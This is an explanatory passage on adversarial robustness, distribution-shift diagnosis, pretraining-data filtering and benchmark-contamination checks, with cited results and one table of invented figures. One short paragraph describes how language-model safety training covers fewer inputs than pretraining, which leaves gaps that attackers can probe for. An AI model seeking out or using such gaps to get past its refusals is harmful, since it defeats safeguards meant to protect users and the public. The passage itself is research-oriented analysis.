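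*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) showed that self-training can make up for the missing labels in the Gaussian model. The two clouds satisfy the cluster assumption, so even a classifier trained on a few labelled examples is right more often than wrong.

Let n₀ be the number of labelled examples that gives reasonable ordinary accuracy, and set σ² = √(n₀d). Carmon and colleagues prove that, for large enough d, the following numbers of examples are enough. The last column uses the values from the example, with n₀ = 1.

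| Goal | Sufficient number of examples | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error of at most 1/3 | n₀ labelled | 1 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1% | 4ε²√(n₀d) labelled | 160 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1% | n₀ labelled and 288ε²√(n₀d) unlabelled | 1 and 11,520 |

The number of examples needed to reach a given robust error grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, whether or not the examples are labelled, so a hundred times as many dimensions would require ten times as many examples.

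The factor of 288 is conservative. In the example, a classifier trained on one labelled input guesses 84% of the labels correctly. Each wrong guess cancels a right one in the average, which leaves 68% of the signal. Compensating for this requires 1/0.68² times as many examples, so about 215 unlabelled inputs are as useful as 100 labelled ones.

Irrelevant data do more harm. Carmon and colleagues considered a dataset in which only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs come from the two clouds and the rest are noise. The signal in the average is multiplied by α, so the total number of unlabelled inputs must grow by a factor of 1/α², and the number of relevant ones by 1/α. If half of the inputs are irrelevant, 860 are needed instead of 215. If nine in ten are irrelevant, 21,500 are needed, of which 2,150 are relevant. A large collection that covers the task can therefore be less useful than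 a much smaller one with less irrelevant material, at least for this method.

### Half a million extra images

Carmon and colleagues then tried the method on CIFAR-10. People had picked and labelled its 50,000 training images from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Most images in that collection don't belong to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so the researchers trained a classifier to recognise those classes and an eleventh class for everything else. They used it to select 500,000 more images, leaving out any that closely resembled a test image. An ordinary network predicted labels for the new images, and the researchers then used adversarial training to train a second network on all 550,000.

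Adversarial training with added unlabelled images and guessed labels gave a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for the best earlier method without extra data. Ordinary accuracy also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. The unlabelled images helped against attacks only when training included attacks. Without adversarial training, the same images and guessed labels gave an ordinary accuracy of 96.4% and a robust accuracy of zero.

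These scores are upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them. The researchers also measured certified accuracy, the share of images for which they could guarantee that no allowed change would alter the answer. The extra images also raised certified accuracy, from 58.6% to 63.8% at a smaller limit of 2/255.

With SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street, the researchers could directly test how much the missing labels matter, because the extra images had labels that they could hide.

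| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy (limit 4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| 73,000 labelled | 94.7% | 75.3% |
| The same and 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1% | 86.0% |
| All 604,000 labelled | 97.5% | 86.4% |

The extra images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points without their labels, and the labels added only another 0.4.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently reached much the same theory in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, and their analysis helps to explain why labels matter so little. A model fails under attack either because its original answer was wrong or because a small change to the input alters its answer. Only the first kind of failure depends on the label, but the second is the larger problem for adversarially trained networks. A network can learn to keep its answers stable on any image, labelled or not. Consistent with this, unlabelled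 images still improved robust accuracy by 6.3 points when 48% of the guessed labels were wrong.

The choice of unlabelled images mattered more. Robust accuracy was 54.1% with 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, and 5.5 points lower when the unlabelled images came from the web collection. With the full labelled set, increasing the number of web images from 200,000 to 500,000 lowered robust accuracy from 53.4% to 49.0%. Uesato and colleagues attribute this drop to the larger set's less relevant images. Carmon and colleagues improved robust accuracy with 500,000 images from the same collection, but they had trained their selection classifier to reject images outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

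### Pretraining against attacks

Both teams added unlabelled data while training on the task. Hendrycks and colleagues instead pretrained a network adversarially on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it adversarially on CIFAR-10 for only five passes. Robust accuracy rose from 45.8% to 57.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.3% to 33.5% on CIFAR-100, while ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

The pretraining photos didn't have to show the same things as the test photos. Removing the classes related to CIFAR-10 lowered a smaller network's score by only about one point. Irrelevant inputs in the Gaussian model are pure noise, but a network can still learn from a photo of a chair to ignore small changes to edges and textures. The pretraining did have to include attacks, since pretraining on unaltered photos gave little robustness.

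Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it. A more thorough attack, tried on a tenth of the test images, reduced the 57.4% figure to 52.9%.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

Developers have since replaced most of the extra web images with generated ones. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 55.3% with no generated images, 64.0% with 1 million, 67.3% with 20 million and 70.7% with 50 million, though the last result also used a much larger network. The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so its images added no coverage beyond that dataset. They seem to help by giving adversarial training many more examples of the kinds of image already in the dataset.

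Huang and colleagues raised accuracy a little further by also training the classifier to match the generator's internal features. The table gives their best results.

| Dataset | Limit on each pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 70.0% | 37.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 76.3% | 56.4% |

The ImageNet network started from DINOv3, a model pretrained on images without labels. It still needed adversarial training, and about a quarter of the photos it classified correctly could be altered to fool it.

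More data and computing power alone may not close the gap. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024) reached 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They fitted curves to many smaller training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. That estimate extends the curves by a factor of up to a billion and assumes the same training methods, so it is better evidence that those methods are inefficient than that human performance is out of reach.

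The predicted limit of 90% may be partly due to the test. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the altered images, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like its original class. At 32 × 32 pixels, a change of 8/255 is sometimes enough to make a blurry horse look like something else. A model that sees such images as people do would be marked wrong on them.

Broad pretraining on captioned images doesn't solve the problem either. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP matched very strongly to a caption such as "a photo of a bedroom". They estimated that these images varied in more than 135,000 independent directions out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photos. A caption of random letters gave much the same result. If the images that CLIP matches strongly to a bedroom caption extend in nearly every direction, almost any image is close to one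 of them, and a small change is enough to turn it into one.

Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, as this explanation predicts. But the sampling started from random noise. If small changes to the noise are enough to make a network classify it confidently, the samples will keep most of the noise's variety. The high dimension may therefore be partly another sign of the weakness rather than its cause.

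### Where safety training reaches less far than pretraining

Language models have a related problem. They gain most of their abilities in pretraining, and developers then train them to refuse harmful requests. This safety training covers far fewer kinds of input than pretraining does. A model can therefore handle some kinds of input competently without having learned to refuse harmful requests in them, which gives attackers a reason to look for such inputs. Broader pretraining may widen the gap unless developers broaden the safety training too.

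## Experiments that tell the causes of failure apart

Suppose a pretrained classifier labels 91% of daytime animal photos correctly but only 60% of night ones. Several faults could cause that drop, and they need different remedies. More unlabelled night photos would help a model that had never seen animals in the dark, but not one that had learned from its labelled data to recognise sofas instead of animals. High accuracy at night would also be ambiguous, because the test photos may have been in the pretraining data.

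A researcher can decide between two explanations by changing something that should affect the result under only one of them. The first five explanations below are for a failure at night, and the last is for a success.

| Explanation | What to change | Result to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining data didn't cover night photos | Put unlabelled night photos into the pretraining data in growing doses, at constant total size | Night accuracy rises with the dose, and day accuracy hardly moves |
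| The data covered night photos, but the model didn't link them to day photos | Add in-between photos, such as animals at dusk, and compare with adding as many ordinary night photos | The in-between photos raise night accuracy more |
| Fine-tuning discarded the link | Adapt the same pretrained model more lightly | Night accuracy rises, even if day accuracy falls a little |
| The labels were biased or ambiguous | Add a few labelled day photos that break the pattern, such as cats on lawns | Accuracy rises on night photos that break the pattern |
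| The right label for the same input changed | Ask the people who labelled the new data to relabel some of the old | Their labels differ from the old ones |
| The model had memorised the test photos | Test it on newly taken photos of the same kind | Accuracy is lower on the new photos |

### Tests that need no new pretraining

A sensible first experiment is to train the same network from random weights on the same labels, to check whether pretraining contributes anything. That network will usually be less accurate by day as well, so comparing raw night scores would confuse robustness with general accuracy. In their experiments with tinted and upside-down photos, Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested networks trained from scratch after different numbers of passes through the data, which gave them a full baseline for measuring effective robustness from a few training runs. Comparing against a network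 trained from scratch can't show which pretraining data were responsible for any gain.

Comparing full fine-tuning with linear probing also takes little compute. Linear probing leaves the pretrained features unchanged, so it should do better at night if full fine-tuning distorted them. Kumar and colleagues found that it did better on most of the shifts they tested. But a probe trained on biased labels also learns the bias, so the features may still be fine even if both methods fail.

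The counterexamples should all be day photos, so that they carry no information about the night. They should be compared with the same number of ordinary labelled day photos, because any extra labels might help a little. If fifty photos of cats on lawns and dogs on sofas raise night accuracy far more than fifty typical photos do, that would suggest the labels caused the failure.

Relabelling also needs a comparison, because people disagree even when the rules stay the same. Suppose a forum's current moderators relabel last year's comments and disagree with the old labels on 20% of them. If two of last year's moderators disagreed with each other on 5%, most of the 20% disagreement probably comes from a change in the rules.

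### Retraining the last layer

A network may have learned everything it needs for night photos while its last layer makes poor use of it. To find out, a researcher can freeze the rest of the network and retrain the last layer on labelled photos from the shifted domain. Shi, Torr and colleagues (2022), in *How Robust is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?*, define the last layer's bias as

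b = acc₂(f, c₂) − acc₂(f, c₁),

where f is the frozen network, c₁ is a last layer trained on reference labels, c₂ is one trained on shifted labels, and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test set.

Their clearest test uses images that join a handwritten digit to a photo. In training, every 0 appeared with a car and every 1 with a plane. In the shifted images the pairing was random, and the model had to identify the object in the photo. The researchers compared ordinary supervised networks with two kinds that learned without labels: self-supervised networks, which match altered copies of an image, and autoencoders, which compress an image and reconstruct it. They repeated the comparison on Camelyon17's tumour slides and FMoW's satellite images. Each entry below gives accuracy on the shifted data before and after retraining the last layer.

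| Shifted test | Supervised | Self-supervised | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo joined to a digit | 50.7% → 51.5% | 51.3% → 86.1% | 50.6% → 79.9% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 79.4% → 86.8% | 81.0% → 89.8% | 55.2% → 86.9% |
| Land use, worst region | 28.7% → 35.6% | 22.3% → 29.6% | 15.5% → 22.8% |

On the joined images, all three kinds of network started at chance accuracy, so ordinary testing would not have told them apart. Retraining the last layer showed that the two kinds trained without labels had learned features that distinguish cars from planes, but their original last layers had used the digit instead. The supervised networks had no such features for a new last layer to use. Retraining the last layer with balanced labels would therefore fix the networks trained without labels but not the supervised ones.

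The real datasets gave less dramatic results. On the satellite images, retraining the last layer raised accuracy by about seven points for every method, and the supervised networks remained ahead. They were still 37.7 points less accurate than on the reference data. The gap was only 9.1 points for the self-supervised networks, but they were much less accurate on the reference data. Part of the remaining gap may also come from having fewer labels, since the new last layers were trained on only a tenth of the shifted test set. A fairer comparison would train the original and new last layers on the same number of examples.

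A large gain from retraining the last layer narrows the list of causes, but several remain possible. The old layer could have failed on good features because of biased labels, a missing link between day and night, or a changed rule. Counterexamples and relabelling can then help to tell these causes apart.

Shen and colleagues checked more directly for a missing link in their contrastive models. They trained one linear classifier to recognise the classes in the labelled domain and another to do so in the shifted domain, then compared the directions of the two sets of weights. The cosine similarity was 0.40 on Living-17 and averaged 0.19 on DomainNet. Two random directions among 2,000 features would typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the two classifiers were much more similar than chance would explain, but far from identical. For the night photos, a cosine near zero would mean that the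 features separate cats from dogs both by day and at night, but in unrelated ways, so a last layer trained on day photos would be little use on night ones.

When retraining fails, the network may still contain the missing features in earlier layers. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on those layers as well. With plenty of labels from the shifted data, the best earlier layer of a ResNet beat the usual last-layer features by 16.8 points on coloured digits and by 6.3 on a version of CelebA. For Transformers, the difference was between −0.2 and 1.3 points. Choosing the best of several layers slightly favours the earlier ones, but that can hardly explain the 16.8-point gap.

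A researcher should therefore try earlier layers before concluding that features are missing, and should run the same test on the network as it was before fine-tuning. If the pretrained network passes and the fine-tuned one fails, fine-tuning caused the failure. If both fail, poor coverage in the pretraining data is the more likely cause.

### Changing the pretraining data

Pretraining a model without one kind of data tests coverage directly, as with the CLIP models trained without drawings. It is hard to remove that data without changing the dataset in other ways. For example, deleting five million night photos also makes the dataset smaller, so day photos of the same animals should replace them.

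O'Brien and colleagues did something similar when they removed text about dangerous biology. They trained their filtered models for slightly more than one pass through the remaining text, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion. For one filtered model, they also replaced the documents removed from the last stage of training with harmless ones that contained words from the same list of suspect terms. This kept the amount of scientific text about the same, so a loss of dangerous knowledge couldn't simply be the result of training on less scientific text.

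Repeating data to fill the gap seems tolerable in small amounts. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes models trained on fixed shares of mathematical and web text, with each mathematical text appearing one to four times, depending on the model. The models' predictions of scientific papers and news hardly changed. If the shares had not been fixed, extra repetitions would have displaced web text, and any effect could have come from either change.

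Adding back the night photos in different amounts, such as 5,000, 50,000, 500,000 and 5 million, is more informative than comparing all with none. The amounts increase tenfold because accuracy often rises with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. If accuracy rose steadily on night photos but stayed flat on daytime ones, the result would be hard to explain by anything other than coverage. Adding the same amounts of another unfamiliar kind of image, such as sketches, would show whether any added variety has the same effect.

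When Shen and colleagues added unlabelled images from further DomainNet domains to pretraining, average accuracy under shift rose from 44.9% to 51.7%. This increased both the number and the variety of images, so the gain may have come from either or both.

Their removal of in-between images had better controls. They compared it with random subsets of the same size and with subsets of the images whose domain was hardest for a classifier to identify. Pretraining without the in-between images gave the lowest accuracy under shift at all five sizes. The comparison with the hardest images matters because selecting images with a classifier might lower accuracy whichever images are kept.

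### Checking for memorised test items

A model can't have memorised questions written after its training cutoff, so many researchers treat a drop in accuracy on those questions as a sign that it had seen the older ones during training. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) show in *Test of Time* that whether accuracy drops depends on how the questions are written.

Researchers collected mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period and used a language model to turn theorems from the papers into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models were on average 2.2 points more accurate on problems from papers published after the models' training cutoffs. But when the researchers had models fill in words blanked out of the papers' abstracts, the models usually scored lower on newer papers. On an earlier collection of papers, Llama 3.1 405B's score fell from 48.1% to 42.9%. Rewriting the questions also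 removed the drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark.

The absence of a drop is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't trained on the sources. The model may have trained on a paper without learning anything that helps with a rewritten problem. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) adds that new items can follow a pattern so common in the training data that a model can answer them without reasoning in the intended way. The pretrained forecasters had this advantage on Wikipedia page views from 2026 because they had trained on billions of older ones.

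Developers can learn more by inserting test items on purpose. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained language models in pairs, one on ordinary web text and the other on the same text with benchmark questions and other passages mixed in. It randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so easy questions were no more likely than hard ones to have many copies, which is seldom true of accidental leaks. The main experiment tested every combination of two model sizes and two corpus sizes. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, so the effect depended on a text's share of the training data.

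The inserted items can also help to correct a score. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to calibrate an estimate of whether the model has memorised each of the other items. Dropping the items flagged as memorised corrects the score if items leaked at random, but not if the leaks depended on difficulty.

Suppose a model would correctly answer 80% of a test's 50 easy questions and 20% of its 50 hard ones, for a true score of 50%. If 30 of the hard questions leak and the model answers them all correctly, its score rises to 74%. Dropping those 30 leaves 44 correct answers out of 70, or 63%, which is still too high because the remaining questions are easier on average. To recover the true score, the developer must estimate how many of the 30 the model would have answered correctly without the leak, which here is six.

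As few as ten inserted items were enough to calibrate the simplest detectors. These detectors did little better than chance on items that appeared once, and were almost perfect on items with 64 or more copies. Leaks with fewer copies may also inflate benchmark scores less. In *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025), four copies of a benchmark's questions raised accuracy by about one point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

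### A complete design for day and night

Poor coverage and biased labelled data can occur together, so testing one remedy at a time may hide how much these problems matter. A crossed design tries every combination of pretraining set and labelled set. For the cat-and-dog classifier, it could use two pretraining sets, each with 100 million unlabelled photos. One has no night photos, and in the other, 5 million night photos replace day photos of the same animals. It could also use two labelled sets, each with 10,000 day photos. In the biased set, 90% of the cats are on sofas and 90% of the dogs are on lawns. In the balanced set, half of the cats and half of the dogs are on sofas, and the rest are on lawns.

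The researcher pretrains one network on each unlabelled set, then fine-tunes a separate copy of every pretrained network on each labelled set. The test photos show every combination of animal and setting equally often. "Usual" means cats on sofas and dogs on lawns, and "unusual" means cats on lawns and dogs on sofas. The accuracies below are invented.

| Pretraining data | Labels | Day | Night, usual | Night, unusual | Night, all |
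|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No night photos | Biased | 72% | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| No night photos | Balanced | 91% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Night photos | Biased | 72% | 86% | 40% | 63% |
| Night photos | Balanced | 91% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The main effect of a factor is its average effect over both settings of the other factor. For night accuracy:

- effect of covering the night: ((63 − 55) + (85 − 61)) / 2 = 16 points
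- effect of balancing the labels: ((61 − 55) + (85 − 63)) / 2 = 14 points
- interaction: (85 − 61) − (63 − 55) = 16 points

The interaction is how much more night photos help once the labels are balanced. A developer who began with both faults and tried each remedy alone would see gains of only 8 and 6 points, and might give up on both, even though together they gain 30 points.

Pretraining on night photos leaves day accuracy unchanged, so it hasn't improved the classifier in general. With biased labels, the gap in accuracy between usual and unusual settings is 46 points even after this pretraining, which suggests that the classifier still relies on the furniture.

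Interactions can appear or disappear when the measurement scale changes, because a gain from 85% to 90% may be harder to achieve than one from 55% to 60%. After the probit transform, balancing the labels adds 0.15 without night photos and 0.70 with them, so the interaction here is not just an artifact of using percentages.

Training runs also vary by chance. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 3 points between independent runs, an interaction calculated from one run of each combination would have a standard error of 6 points, since it combines four accuracies. Five runs of each would reduce that to 2.7 points. They would need only ten pretrained networks rather than twenty, because each network can be fine-tuned on both sets of labels. The researcher could fine-tune every network lightly as well as fully to test for distorted features, with little extra computation.

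Real crossed experiments can show the opposite interaction. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models that had to learn rules about the roles of tokens in a sequence. Its experiments varied the number of different tokens and how strongly training tied each token to one role, then reversed the roles in the test. With 100 tokens, models did well when training had no such bias and failed when the bias was complete. With a larger vocabulary, they did well at every level of bias, perhaps because the variety and the bias were in the same training data and many separate associations are harder to learn than one rule. Unlabelled night photos, in contrast, add nothing that would train a classifier to ignore the sofa.

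### What can spoil the comparison

Replacing night photos with day photos may change more than the lighting. Suppose cats make up half of the animals in the day photos but three quarters in the night photos. Replacing the night photos would then also lower the share of cats, unless the researcher matched the replacements by animal. Night photos are also often blurred, so part of the effect could come from image quality.

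If the web data contain 5 million night photos and a filter removes 95% of them, 250,000 remain. When accuracy follows the logarithm of frequency, this twentyfold reduction may lower accuracy only slightly. A small drop after imperfect filtering is therefore poor evidence that coverage doesn't matter. Checking a random sample of the photos left after filtering by hand would show roughly how many night photos remain.

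Filters also remove too much. O'Brien and colleagues' strict filter removed every document containing at least two words from its list, which was 9.4% of the text in the last stage of training. Adding a classifier to check those documents reduced the share to 5.0%, so nearly half of the text the strict filter removed was classified as harmless.

Checks for leaked test items should cover both the training data and the test. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports both checks for a method of selecting pretraining text that had beaten random selection by 2.05 points. The advantage was 2.10 points after dropping the 163 test questions that overlapped with the training text, and retraining without the overlapping text also indicated that the overlap did not explain the advantage. The overlap check looked for shared runs of 13 words, so paraphrased questions could still have contributed.

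Because pretraining is expensive, most researchers use small models and hope the results hold for larger ones. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change in settings can reverse a result. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on two versions of a web dataset, one with stricter removal of duplicates. The looser version produced the better model at one learning rate (the size of each training step), but the stricter version did at a slightly higher rate. Using identical settings for every dataset may therefore favour one of them.

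The researchers' remedy is to train the small models with a very low learning rate. The result then depends mostly on whether a small step on the training data also improves predictions on the validation data, and less on how large steps affect training on that dataset. Across 23 datasets, the small model's ranking then had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from billion-parameter models, each tuned for its own dataset. But the researchers ranked datasets by average loss, which may not predict accuracy under shift, and a billion parameters is still small.

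Some effects also appear only in larger models, so a manipulation that does nothing in a small model may still matter in a large one. Bordt and Pawelczyk mixed school mathematics problems into pretraining and saw a benefit in models with at least 546 million parameters, but not in one with 179 million. The effect of leaked benchmark questions also grew with model size.

### Does one shifted test predict another?

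The result of even a well-controlled experiment may hold only for the shift it tested. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, from December 2025, examines this for two families of language models, OPT and OLMo 2, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned each model on at most 128 sentence pairs from MNLI or a similar dataset, SNLI, then tested it on seven other datasets for much the same task.

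No model did well on every test set. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT model scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing would score 50%. Whether it looked more robust than the largest OLMo 2 model depended on the test set. The OLMo 2 model scored higher on PAWS (69.6%) but lower on SciTail, a set of science questions (60.7%, compared with 76.8% for the OPT model).

Scores on different tests tend to rise together simply because a model is getting better at the task. To remove that effect, the researchers tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning and predicted its accuracy on every shifted test from its reference accuracy. The residual on test d at checkpoint t is

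e(d, t) = actual accuracy − predicted accuracy.

They then correlated the residuals of each pair of tests. A positive correlation means when a model does better than expected on one test, it tends to do so on the other. Some pairs had a positive correlation in one model and a negative one in another, and neither larger models nor a different training set produced a stable pattern.

The finding is a good reason to use several shifted tests, but it doesn't prove that robustness is specific to each one. Many scores were close to guessing, especially OPT's on PAWS and WNLI, another of the seven tests. Residuals there would be mostly noise, which weakens any correlation. The method also compares checkpoints of a single model, so it can't rule out that some pretrained models are more robust than others across many shifts. The researchers couldn't establish whether the models had seen the test sets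 in pretraining, although outright memorisation seems unlikely given the scores. It would be sensible to test the cat-and-dog classifier on photos taken at dusk, in snow and with infrared cameras, as well as on ordinary night photos.

### Which experiments are affordable

Anyone who can query a model can test it on new items, whatever its size. Retraining the last layer, trying lighter adaptation and adding counterexamples require access to the weights, so outsiders can run these experiments on open-weight models. With closed models, outsiders depend on the fine-tuning the developer offers, which rarely includes access to internal features.

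Removing a domain from pretraining takes far more computation, mainly because the model has to be trained again. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% as much computation as training did. Training each of their models took about 2.3 × 10²² operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The largest Llama 3 model, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, took about 1,600 times as many. Few laboratories would repeat a run of that size to learn what one kind of text contributes, and outside researchers couldn't do so without the data. Image models take less computation to train, and public web datasets have let university groups retrain CLIP many times.

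Continuing training from a saved checkpoint takes much less compute. Wen and colleagues did this with a 32-billion-parameter model because training it from scratch was too expensive. Researchers can add a domain this way, but they can't remove what the model has already learned. The method may also exaggerate the benefit of added data, since Bordt and Pawelczyk found signs that data from late in training influences models most. Wei and colleagues found that the Hubble models could forget texts that appeared only early in training.

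Several experiments can also share one pretraining run. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten into the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, changing 1.8% of its data. The model's accuracy on unrelated questions was 55.2%, compared with 55.5% for a model trained without the experiments. They checked beforehand for interference by briefly training a checkpoint on each experiment's data and measuring the outcomes of the others. They found no significant interference, although in the same check on ordinary benchmarks, training on the answers to one science test raised accuracy on a harder one by 6.2 points. Sharing a run suits small additions, such as made-up facts or copied test items, but a larger change, such as removing every night photo, could affect the whole model and disturb the other experiments.

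Frontier developers could use the same approach in training runs they already plan. Wei and colleagues note in their work on correcting scores that the makers of the open model Apertus inserted test texts into its training data to study memorisation. A developer could also pick a few small subjects or image styles at random, leave them out of the pretraining data and publish the list afterwards. Outsiders could then test a frontier model on unfamiliar inputs without seeing the rest of its data.
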